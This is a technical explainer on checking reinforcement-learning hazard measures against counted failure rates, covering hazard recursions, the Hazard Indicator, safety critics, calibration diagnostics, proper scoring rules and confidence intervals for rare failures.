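# Validating a Probabilistic Hazard Measure Against the Observed Failure Rates of Learned Policies

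## What is a probabilistic hazard measure, and what is it compared with?

A probabilistic hazard measure is a computed number meant to express how likely a system is to fail, either from a given state or when run in a given way. Such measures are common in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers use them to keep an agent away from dangerous situations during training and to decide whether a finished controller is safe enough to run. Both uses assume that the number is related to how often the agent will actually fail. To check this, researchers run the trained agent many times, count the failures and compare the result with the computed probability. Most of the difficulty lies in making sure that both figures describe the same agent, dangers and period of time.

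### States, policies and failures

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026) uses the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a reward with a discount factor. The reward and discount factor shape what the agent learns, but they aren't needed to calculate how often a fixed policy fails. An environment is stochastic if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

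The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption makes it possible to assign a hazard to a state. If a robot's motor wears out over the day and the state description leaves out the wear, the same state carries different risks in the morning and the evening, and no single hazard value is correct for both.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, and a learned policy is one produced by training. It may always pick the same action in the same state, or it may draw its action from a probability distribution. Fixing the policy leaves no decisions open, so the process becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method that builds this chain by querying the trained policy. The modeller also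 chooses which states count as failures and sets the horizon, the number of steps within which a failure must occur to count.

Write h(s, l) for the probability that an agent which starts in state s and follows the policy π enters a failure state within l steps. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a recursion that works backwards from the end of the horizon. Written for a policy that may randomise, it has three cases:

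- h(s, l) = 1 if s is a failure state;
- h(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a failure state;
- otherwise, h(s, l) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, l − 1).

The last line averages the chance of failing in the remaining steps, first over the possible next states and then over the actions the policy might pick. This chance is trivial to compute when no steps remain, so one starts there and fills in a table for one step, two steps and so on up to l. The policy appears explicitly in the formula. A hazard is on-policy if it is computed for the same policy whose failures one later counts, and only an on-policy hazard is a direct prediction of that count.

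### Ten steps beside a drop

Suppose an agent walks ten steps along the edge of a drop, with a 2% chance at each step of being pushed toward it. Assume for simplicity that every push causes a fall and that a fall ends the episode (one run of the policy from a start state until it succeeds, fails, stops or reaches a time limit). With one step to go, the probability of falling is 0.02. With two steps to go, it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0396. Continuing this recursion back to the start gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3% per episode. Adding 2% for each of the ten steps would give 20%, which is slightly too high because the agent can fall only once per episode.

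In ordinary speech, the 2% and the 18.3% are both hazards, and confusing them can easily spoil a comparison. The 2% is the per-step hazard, the probability of failing at the next step given that the episode is still running. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, uses the same definition. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event is the agent's first "claim", a move that ends the run. If λₜ is the per-step hazard at step t, the probability of failing within l steps is one minus the product of (1 − λₜ) over those steps.

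The condition "still running" matters when counting failures. Out of 1,000 walks along the edge, about 20 end at the first step but only about 17 at the tenth. The risk per step is still 2%, because only about 834 agents are still walking by the tenth step. Over the whole experiment, one expects 183 falls in roughly 9,150 steps taken, which is also 2%. An evaluator who divided by the 10,000 planned steps would get 1.8% and might wrongly conclude that the measure is slightly too high.

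A constant per-step hazard is the simplest case, and some researchers have tried it on much larger systems. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent's chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the task's length, as if the task were a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The same ratio holds in the edge walk, where an agent has an even chance of lasting about 34 steps and an 80% chance of lasting about 11.

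Ord has since concluded that the hazard of AI agents declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same declining curve. The same effect appears on the edge if half the walks take place in calm air with no pushes and half in gusts with a 4% chance of a push at every step. The pooled hazard starts at 2% and drops to about 1.6% by the tenth step, because the calm walks make up a growing share of the survivors. About 16.8% of walks end in a fall, compared with 18.3% under a constant 2% hazard. Yet the hazard within each walk is constant, so a per-step figure from pooled runs need not describe any particular run.

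### What the count estimates

The hazard measure is compared with the observed failure rate, which is the share of episodes that end in failure under a stated policy, set of start states and horizon. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) write each run as a trace of random disturbances, one per step, and define an indicator that equals 1 if the trace leads to failure and 0 otherwise. The true failure probability is the expected value of this indicator. Nobody can observe that value directly, so one estimates it by running n episodes and dividing the number of failures by n.

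The true failure probability is a third quantity, distinct from both the computed hazard and the observed count. Suppose the modeller assumed a 2% push probability along the edge, but the real figure is 3%. The computed hazard is 18.3%, the true failure probability is 26.3%, and a thousand walks might produce 255 falls. The difference between those 255 falls and the expected 263 is due to chance, and more walks would shrink it as a proportion of the total. The gap between 18.3% and 26.3% is an error in the measure, which would remain however many walks were run. The evaluator sees only the 18.3% and the 255, and has to work out how much of the difference is due to chance and how much to error in the measure.

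Before comparing a predicted hazard with an observed failure rate, the evaluator has to make sure that both refer to the same quantity. Differences in start states are a common source of mismatch. If half the episodes begin at the far end of the edge and half begin midway, with five steps to go, the hazards are 18.3% and 9.6%, and the expected failure rate over all episodes is 14.0%. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022), which extends their earlier analysis to policies that randomise, specifies everything the comparison needs: the possible initial states, the failure states, the number of steps, and an error threshold. But it checks whether the failure probability stays below the threshold from every start state. In the example above, that worst case is 18.3%, and an observed rate of 14% would be no evidence against it. A worst-case figure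 is an upper bound, so an evaluator who treats it as a forecast will find it pessimistic even when it is exactly right.

### The Hazard Indicator

Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, proposed a measure small enough to check by hand. The Hazard Indicator of a state s is the sum, over all failure states, of the probability of reaching each one from s in at most l steps. Their Risk Indicator multiplies each probability by the cost of that failure before adding. The Risk Indicator is an expected cost, so its natural counterpart is the average cost per episode, and it has no direct bearing on a failure rate.

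Their main example is a grid of 10 by 6 cells with one failure cell, at row 4 and column 2. The agent moves up, down, left or right with probability 1/4 each, and l is three. Starting directly below the failure cell, the agent reaches it on the first move with probability 1/4. After any other first move, it needs exactly three moves in total, and there are five such routes: right-left-up, right-up-left, left-right-up, left-up-right and down-up-up. Each has probability 1/64, so the score is 1/4 + 5/64, or about 0.33. The recursion gives the same answer.

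The hazard of 0.33 is for an agent that picks directions at random, and training does not aim to produce such an agent. If moves are deterministic, so the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, a policy that never moves up can't reach the row above, and its hazard in the same cell is exactly 0. If instead 2% of moves slip upward whatever direction the agent chose, a policy that always heads right has a 2% chance of failing on the first step. After that step, the agent is no longer under the failure cell and never moves back left, so its three-step hazard is 0.02. The cell and the horizon are the same in all three cases, so the hazard differs only because of the policy and the slips.

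Fiorino and colleagues vary the odds in one experiment, where the agent goes up with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. The cell below the failure cell then scores about 0.78 by the same arithmetic. They describe the change as a systemic disturbance, like a steady wind. But a policy that chose each direction with those same probabilities would produce identical scores, because their definition uses a single distribution over moves and doesn't separate the policy from the disturbance. This may do little harm if the measure is used to steer an agent early in training, when the agent mostly explores at random. It is a serious gap if the measure is used to predict a trained agent's failures, because training changes the agent's choices but not the disturbance.

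Fiorino and colleagues describe the measure as the probability of reaching a failure state within l steps, but their formula gives the probability of being in that state at step l. The two agree only if failure ends the episode, so that an agent that enters the failure cell stays there. If the agent could leave, its chance of being in the failure cell at the third step would be 9/64, about 0.14, which is less than half the 0.33 chance of reaching it within three steps.

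Adding the probabilities for several failure states also depends on failure ending the episode. If it does, each run can end in at most one failure state, so the probabilities add up to the probability of failing at all. If it does not, an agent that is certain to pass through two failure states within the horizon has a "probability" of failure of 2, because each state contributes 1. The stated starting rule has a related error. At zero steps it assigns the value 1 to any failure state, regardless of which failure state the probability is for, so if there are two, each gets a total of 2. The intended rule is presumably 1 for the failure state in question and 0 for the other. In his thesis Fiorino describes the failure states as terminal, so the condition holds for the grid, but anyone who applies the index to a task where the agent can recover from a failure has to rewrite it.

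The grid experiments used the indicator to guide exploration. Two standard learning algorithms, Monte Carlo control and Q-learning, trained an agent to cross the grid to a target near a failure cell. Whenever the indicator exceeded a threshold, the agent stopped exploring freely and switched to a guided mode that kept it in lower-scoring states. The experiments with a single failure cell used thresholds of 0.12 and 0.33. The four cells next to the failure cell score 0.328 and the four diagonal ones score 0.125, so a threshold of 0.12 marks off all eight surrounding cells, while 0.33 marks off only the failure cell. Fiorino and colleagues report that adjusting the threshold reduced or eliminated the possibility of reaching a failure state, and that the agent still learned the shortest safe route.

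Their second test concerned a nuclear medicine department, where a controller sends patients from room to room and a wrong turn can expose someone to radiation. The model has fourteen states, two of them dangerous end states, and the indicator was calculated one step ahead with all available actions equally likely. A threshold of 0.33 prevented every failure during training, whereas 0.5 only made failures less frequent than without the indicator. The list of actions suggests why, since in most of the risky states one action out of two or three leads to danger. Those states score 1/2 or 1/3, which is above 0.33 but not above 0.5.

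These results show that the indicator can keep the agent out of dangerous states. They provide very little evidence about its accuracy as a probability, because the agent's behavior depends only on which scores are above the threshold. If every score and the threshold were halved, the agent would behave exactly as before. Fiorino and colleagues describe their outcomes in words and give no failure counts to compare with the indicator. The failures they discuss also happened during training, while the policy was still changing.

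They also found that large values of l made the indicator less effective, and they advise keeping l small. This makes sense because an agent that wanders at random in a closed grid will eventually enter the failure cell, so as l grows, every score approaches 1 and the map no longer distinguishes between cells. For validation, however, a three-step score doesn't directly measure the failure rate of a whole episode, so an evaluator who keeps l at three must also count failures over three steps.

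### Where the number comes from

Fiorino and colleagues could compute their index exactly because they wrote the transition probabilities themselves. Bacci and Parker also start from a known model, but their states are continuous, so they cannot run the recursion from every possible start. Instead, they group states into regions and compute an upper bound on the failure probability for each region. They tried this on two standard control problems, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum. The physical environment is deterministic, and chance enters through faulty hardware: an action may fail to execute, or it may "stick" and execute twice. When the model is known and the calculation exact, a comparison inside the same simulator mostly tests the software. The observed rate has to approach the computed one as episodes accumulate, and if it does not, there is a mistake in the code or the failures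 were counted under different conditions. We learn about the world from the comparison only when the observed failures come from outside the model.

The transition probabilities are usually unknown and have to be estimated. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the probability model can draw on expert knowledge or on data. If the 2% for the edge came from a log of 2,000 steps containing 40 pushes, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 1.4% to 2.6% per step, or 13% to 23% per ten-step episode. A measure built on such a log could miss the observed failure rate by several percentage points even if the recursion were correct. Fiorino similarly notes that a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, is only as reliable as the model behind it.

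The remaining way is to skip the model and train a predictor directly on experience. In reinforcement learning this is usually a safety critic, a function that estimates the probability of future failure from a state and an action. It needs examples of failure but no transition probabilities. VentureBeat's *Researchers propose safe reinforcement learning algorithm for dangerous scenarios* describes a critic designed to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure, to keep the agent cautious. If such a critic gives 30% along the edge and 18% of walks end in a fall, it is working as designed but is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies.

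## What would count as predicting failure?

A safety critic that gives a 30% chance of a fall where 18% of walks end in one overestimates the risk, but it may still be right about which stretches of the edge are the most dangerous. Whether it predicts failure depends on what is claimed for it. The weakest claim is that episodes with a higher hazard fail more often than episodes with a lower one. A stronger claim is that the hazards add up to the number of failures. A still stronger claim is that the values match the observed frequencies at every level, so that about 1% of the episodes given 1% fail, and about 20% of those given 20%. The strongest claim is that they also match within each policy and each environment. This order is only rough, because a measure that gives every episode the average rate gets the total right but doesn't rank the episodes.

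Doctors and weather forecasters have long had to compare probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes, and most of the tools for doing so come from their fields. Here, an episode that ends in failure corresponds to a patient who falls ill or a day when it rains.

### Ranking

Discrimination is the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. The usual summary is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, and every episode whose hazard exceeds that threshold sets off an alarm. The vertical axis shows the share of failing episodes that set off the alarm, and the horizontal axis shows the share of successful ones. More simply, the AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one failing and one successful episode in which the failing episode had the higher hazard. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support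 medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the equivalent interpretation for patients, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) counts ties as half. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a measure that ranked every failure above every success would score 1.

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 episodes. The measure assigns 1,000 of them a hazard of 1%, another 1,000 a hazard of 5% and the rest 20%, and the three groups have 4, 55 and 190 failures. Pairing each of the 249 failures with each of the 2,751 successes gives 684,999 pairs. The failed episode has the higher hazard in 423,570 pairs, and the two are tied in 209,859. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is about 0.77.

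The AUC depends only on the order of the hazards. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every patient would then appear to be at very low risk. Overestimating the probabilities can also leave the AUC unchanged. Suppose three groups of 1,000 episodes each have true failure probabilities of 0.5%, 2% and 8%, and a measure gives them 5%, 20% and 80%. Each estimate is ten times too high, but the groups are in the right order. If the groups fail at their true rates, the measure predicts 1,050 failures and 105 occur, yet its AUC is 0.75, the same as for the true probabilities.

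That 0.75 is also the highest score possible for a measure that uses only an episode's group. Most episodes in the riskiest group succeed and a few in the safest one fail, because each outcome is random. In the walk along the edge, every episode has the same 18.3% hazard, so a measure that gives exactly 18.3% for each has an AUC of 0.5. A low AUC in a stochastic environment may therefore mean that the measure is poor or that the cases differ little in risk.

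Two measures can rank almost equally well and still lead to very different decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A filter that halts an agent at a 20% hazard would have the same problem. The guided exploration in Fiorino and colleagues' grid also relied on a threshold, and it is at most evidence that their measure ranks well.

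### The total, and each level of hazard

The simplest check on the hazard values themselves is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of failures counted divided by the number the measure predicted. The predicted number is the sum of the hazards over all episodes. For the 3,000 episodes above, it is 10 + 50 + 200 = 260.

| Predicted hazard | Episodes | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Ratio |
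|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 55 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 0.95 |
| All | 3,000 | 260 | 249 | 0.96 |

Even an overall ratio as good as 0.96 gives almost no information about the lowest group, where the measure predicted two and a half times as many failures as occurred. If the true failure rate were 1%, chance alone would produce four or fewer failures in about 3% of such samples. Here the error is at least on the side of caution. If the groups had instead produced 25, 55 and 169 failures, the overall ratio would be the same, but the episodes predicted to be safest would have failed at two and a half times the predicted rate.

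Medical statisticians sort such checks into four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate, which the overall ratio tests. ADNEX failed this check in a later group of 894 patients, where cancers were 23% more common than it predicted (a ratio of 1.23), even though its AUC was 0.91.

Weak calibration also requires the right amount of spread. To test this, one fits a straight line, a + b · logit(h), to the log-odds of failure, where logit(h) is ln(h / (1 − h)). A slope b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with values too high for the riskiest cases and too low for the safest. A slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. For the three groups the slope is about 1.04, which again looks excellent. But the two groups with the most failures dominate the fit, and the four failures in the lowest group have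 little effect on it. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) warn that a good intercept and slope do not guarantee a good match along the whole curve.

Moderate calibration, the third claim from the opening list, means that among cases given a hazard of r, a share r fail. As a formula, P(Y = 1 | h = r) = r for every r, where Y is 1 if the episode fails. The standard way to show this is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability. Points on the diagonal are correct, and points below it are overestimates. The three groups lie 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points from the diagonal, so on ordinary axes the lowest group looks about as good as the other two. Ratios or logarithmic axes make its error visible. They suit hazard measures better because the difference between 0.4% and 1% is large for anyone affected by the failures.

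When nearly every episode has a different hazard, the evaluator has to group episodes, and the grouping can change how well the predictions appear to match the observed failure rates. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They recommend deriving the bins from the data by sorting the cases by predicted probability and merging neighbouring ones until the observed frequency never falls as the prediction rises. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it assumes that the measure ranks episodes correctly on the whole. If episodes in some range of higher hazards failed less often, the diagram would show a flat line there instead of a drop, so it is worth checking the raw counts too.

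A significance test is a poor substitute for these pictures. The traditional test, Hosmer–Lemeshow, adds up the squared gaps between observed and predicted counts, each divided by its expected variance. For the three groups the sum is about 4.8, which with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.19, so the test does not reject the measure despite the ratio of 0.4. With ten times as many episodes and the same failure rates, the sum would be 48 and the test would reject the measure decisively, even though the measure would be no better or worse than before. Van Calster's two groups both advise against the test, and the 2024 guidance recommends reliability diagrams with confidence intervals.

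Newer tests repair some of the technical faults. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes consistency sampling, which uses resampled data to find how large a calibration error would appear by chance if the predictions were correct. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size. Neither removes the basic limitation that a p-value depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data, while someone deciding whether to trust a hazard measure needs to know the size of the error.

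### Within each policy and environment

A measure can match the observed failure rate at every probability it predicts and still be wrong about every policy. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance of failure to each of 2,000 episodes, half run by a policy that fails 5% of the time and half by one that fails 15% of the time. About 200 episodes fail, as predicted. If the developers then deploy only the second policy, they get 50% more failures than the measure predicts.

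Averaging over environments can hide the same kind of error. When half the edge walks are calm and half gusty, 16.8% end in a fall. A measure that assigns every walk a 16.8% chance of a fall is perfectly calibrated over the mixture, even though the calm walks never fail and the gusty ones fail 33.5% of the time. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calls this kind of cancellation the worst failure mode for safety, because a forecaster can look sound overall while being overconfident where it reports the least uncertainty.

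Strong calibration, the highest level in the medical hierarchy, requires predictions to match observed frequencies for every combination of the model's inputs. Van Calster and colleagues consider this practically unachievable and suggest, as an intermediate step, separate reliability diagrams for subgroups, including subgroups that the model's inputs do not distinguish. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports similar checks by hospital facility, race and gender. For a hazard measure, the natural way to define subgroups is by policy, environment and kind of start state.

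What we can expect of the measure depends on its inputs. If it has no information about the wind, 16.8% is the best estimate it can give, and splitting the walks into calm and gusty shows that an input is missing. If it does receive the wind speed, the same split shows that it uses that input incorrectly. Either way, knowing only that the measure worked on the mixture does not justify using it on gusty days alone. This matters especially for learned policies, because developers usually want to know the hazard of a policy that was not in the mixture.

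### A safe upper bound

Some measures, such as Bacci and Parker's computed bounds or a critic trained to overestimate, are meant only as upper bounds on the true failure probability, so only an excess of failures counts against them. The four failures in the lowest group above count as an error if the measure is a forecast, but they are consistent with a bound of 1%. The 55 failures in the middle group exceed the 50 that a bound of 5% allows on average. But a true rate of exactly 5% would produce 55 or more about a quarter of the time, so a one-sided test would not reject the bound.

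Valentin builds this asymmetry into a set of checks that reject overconfident forecasts and accept cautious ones. The checks apply to quantities such as temperature or a robot's position, where overconfidence means the stated intervals are too narrow. For a yes-or-no failure, overconfidence means the hazard is too low. Valentin also adds a tolerance, a small error that engineers agree in advance to accept, because any imperfect forecaster fails an exact test with enough data. The suggested tolerances, from 0.01 to 0.05, are for the coverage of intervals and don't transfer well to rare failures, since adding 0.01 to a bound of 1% doubles it.

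The obvious weakness of the claim is that a bound of 1 satisfies it for every policy in every environment but is useless, so an evaluator should report how tight the bound is as well as whether it held, for example as the ratio of the bound to the observed rate. Total failures can also be within the limit when one group exceeds its bound. If three groups of 1,000 runs have bounds of 1%, 5% and 20% and failures of 30, 50 and 170, the total of 250 is below the 260 allowed, but the first group fails at three times its bound.

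A bound can also pass easily because the sample is small. If the bound is 1%, the true failure rate is 3% and there are 100 episodes, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the bound only if there are four or more failures. There are three or fewer about 65% of the time, so a bound that is wrong by a factor of three usually passes. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a test of this sort for calibration, in which the data must establish that calibration is good. For a bound, the data would have to rule out a failure rate above it, so a small experiment would correctly fail to support the bound.

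### One score for the whole forecast

Two measures are easier to compare with a single number that reflects both ranking and calibration. A scoring rule provides one by assigning a penalty to each prediction after the episode ends, and the evaluator averages the penalties. The Brier score uses the squared error (h − y)², where h is the hazard and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic score uses −ln h if the episode fails and −ln(1 − h) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both, though some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), reverse the signs and treat scores as rewards.

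Both rules are strictly proper, which means that the true probability, and no other number, gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true failure probability is p, the expected penalty for the prediction h is

p(1 − h)² + (1 − p)h² = p(1 − p) + (h − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is smallest when h = p. A forecaster who believes the risk is p therefore has no reason to report anything else.

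By contrast, absolute error, |h − y|, is minimized by predicting zero whenever failure is less likely than success. On the edge walk, predicting the true failure probability of 18.3% has an expected penalty of about 0.30, while predicting zero has an expected penalty of only 0.18. This matters because developers use the score to choose between versions of a hazard measure and tune its parameters. If they used absolute error, they would end up preferring a measure that rates every situation as safe.

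Murphy's decomposition, published in 1973, splits the Brier score into three parts. For predictions that take a few distinct values, with nₖ episodes given hₖ and an observed failure rate of oₖ among them, an overall rate of ō and N episodes in all, it is

Brier = ō(1 − ō) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ(hₖ − oₖ)².

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on how common failure is. The second, resolution, is the credit for sorting episodes into groups with different observed failure rates. The third is the penalty for miscalibration, which meteorologists confusingly call reliability, so a reliability of zero is ideal. For the three groups, the terms are 0.0761, 0.0062 and 0.00005, and the score is 0.0700. The lowest group contributes less than a quarter of the tiny miscalibration term. The measure that was ten times too high has a miscalibration term of 0.184 and a total score of 0.217,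 more than six times the score from predicting the average rate of 3.5% for every episode.

The Brier score is therefore poor at detecting errors in predictions of rare failures. If a policy fails once in a thousand episodes and the measure gives a probability of one in a million, correcting the measure would lower its expected Brier score by about 0.1%. The wrong measure's expected logarithmic score is about 75% higher than the correct one's, so the error is easy to detect with that score if there are enough episodes.

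The drawback of this sensitivity is that if a measure gives a hazard of exactly zero and the episode fails, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and so is the average. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports an infinite logarithmic score for the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts, even though they did better than a competitor's on the Brier score. It also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as unforgivable. The severity seems more reasonable for a hazard measure, since an operator would take a zero to mean that no precaution is needed. But it also means that a three-step index can't sensibly receive a logarithmic score for whole episodes, because the index is zero for every cell more than three moves from danger.

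When the hazard is used only to trigger an intervention, one threshold matters more than the rest. If a missed failure is nine times as bad as a needless stop, stopping the agent minimizes expected loss when the hazard is above 10%. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot a separate score for every such threshold. A measure whose curve is lower throughout is better under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the better measure depends on the relative harm of the two errors, so a general-purpose score is not enough to choose between them.

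### Simple baselines

A Brier score of 0.0700 means little by itself. If 1% of episodes fail, a measure that assigns every episode a 1% chance of failure scores 0.0099, which looks far better even though the measure uses no information about individual episodes. The score improves as the policy gets safer, regardless of how good the measure is. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations.

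The remedy is to compare the measure with a forecast that anyone could make. For the three groups, a constant 8.3%, the average rate, scores 0.0761. The measure's skill, one minus the ratio of the two scores, is 0.08. This is a modest improvement, but even perfect calibration of the three groups would raise it only to 0.081. The rest of the uncertainty is chance within each group, and only a measure that could tell the episodes in a group apart would reduce it. (Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, so it is safer to choose between measures on the raw scores and use skill to describe the result.)

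The constant in this example is hard to beat because it is calculated from the same episodes used for the test. A fairer baseline uses only information available beforehand, which for a learned policy usually means the failure rate of the previous version. Suppose the previous policy failed in 9% of episodes. Carrying that rate forward predicts 270 failures, and the ratio is 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the hazard measure. Judged by the total alone, the hazard measure is only slightly better than the previous policy's failure rate. Its advantage is that it separates episodes that fail 0.4% of the time from episodes that fail 19% of the time, which no single rate can do.

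If the measure gives only one number per policy, it is harder for it to beat a prediction that the failure rate will stay the same. It has to track changes in the failure rate from one policy to the next. One success proves little, since a policy that has barely changed will fail about as often as before. The informative cases are those where the failure rate changed and the measure changed with it.

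### An index that needed rescaling

Many risk scores are not probabilities, or are probabilities of something other than the failure the evaluator counts. Evaluators usually fit a function to data that converts the scores to probabilities of that failure. The function may be a single factor, the two-parameter logistic line described above, or a flexible curve constrained only to keep rising. Van Calster and colleagues applied the logistic version to ADNEX, which moved ADNEX's reliability curve closer to the diagonal. The conversion cannot improve discrimination, because it preserves the order of the cases.

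For the measure that predicted 1,050 failures when 105 occurred, dividing every hazard by ten makes the ratio of predicted to observed failures exactly 1. This match is not evidence that the measure predicts failure rates, because the evaluator chose the factor to produce it. So far, the data support only a claim about ranking. To claim more, the evaluator has to fix the factor and apply it to new episodes. If the predictions hold up, they support using the measure and the factor together, under conditions like those that supplied the data.

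The rescaled index should be tested on a new policy. Suppose the raw index predicts 900 failures for the next policy, so dividing by the fitted factor of ten gives 90, and 150 occur. The ratio of observed to predicted failures is 1.67, and the correct factor would have been six. The developers could refit the factor to make the numbers agree, but if every policy needs its own factor, someone has to count each policy's failures before the index can predict them. The failure rate then comes from the count, and the index contributes only a ranking of the cases.

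## How do random transitions complicate the comparison?

If an index predicts 90 failures in 3,000 episodes and 150 occur, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because random variation would typically move the count by only about nine. Most gaps between the predicted and observed counts are smaller and harder to interpret. Randomness in the environment can produce such gaps in several ways, and running more episodes removes only some of these gaps.

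### Noise in the count

An episode shows whether the agent failed, but not how close it came. If n independent episodes each fail with probability p, the expected number of failures is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). For 1,000 walks along the edge with p = 18.3%, these are 183 and 12. Even if 18.3% is exactly right, about one such experiment in twenty will produce fewer than 159 falls or more than 207.

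Dividing by n gives the standard error of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for language-model tests scored right or wrong. When failures are rare, the error matters mainly in proportion to the rate. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p r²).

For a failure rate of 1% and a relative standard error of 20%, n is 2,475. An experiment of that size produces about 25 failures, and 1/√25 is 20%, because when failures are rare the precision depends almost entirely on how many occur. A policy that fails once in a thousand episodes needs about 25,000 episodes for the same precision. At that precision, the 95% interval extends about 40% of the estimate on either side, and halving its width takes four times as many episodes.

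The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 37% of 100-episode experiments contain no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%. Across all such experiments, the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools that estimate probabilities from simulated runs use intervals with this kind of defect.

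They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true failure rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, whatever that rate is. The lower end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a count as low, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time. For 10 failures in 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. The Okamoto bound is equally safe but needs far more episodes here, about 461,000 to estimate a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points, because it allows for a true rate of 50%.

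Budde and colleagues also warn against recalculating the interval after every episode and stopping once it is narrow enough. When failures are rare, observing fewer of them makes the interval narrower, so the experiment tends to stop when the count happens to be low.

### Error in the transition model

With a log of 2,000 steps, the prediction for the edge could be anywhere from 13% to 23%. A log of 500 steps with 10 pushes gives the same 2% push probability but is less precise. The standard error is 0.63 percentage points, and the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.77% to 3.23% per step. Putting the two ends through the recursion gives anywhere from about 7% to 28% per episode. (The Clopper–Pearson interval gives about 9% to 31%, so the normal approximation is already rather poor with ten pushes.)

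More test episodes do not narrow this range. Suppose 240 of 1,000 walks end in a fall. If the evaluator treats 18.3% as exact, the observed 24% is nearly five standard errors too high. But error in the log gives the prediction a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points, compared with only 1.2 for the test result. With both included, the gap is about one standard error. The evaluator can conclude that 18.3% was too low for this edge, but has no reason to reject the recursion or the assumption of a constant push probability. A longer log would help test those far more than extra walks would.

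The effect of a per-step error depends on the horizon. The table shows the predicted failure probability at the low end, middle and high end of the interval.

| Horizon in steps | Push 0.77% | Push 2% | Push 3.23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 18.3% | 28.0% |
| 50 | 32.2% | 63.6% | 80.6% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 98.2% | 99.9% |

While the failure probability is small, it is roughly the per-step hazard times the number of steps, so over ten steps an error in the hazard produces an error nearly ten times as large in the failure probability. Over much longer horizons, nearly every walk fails and the predicted failure probabilities converge, but the chance of survival remains very uncertain. At 200 steps, it is 21% at one end of the interval and 0.14% at the other, a factor of 150.

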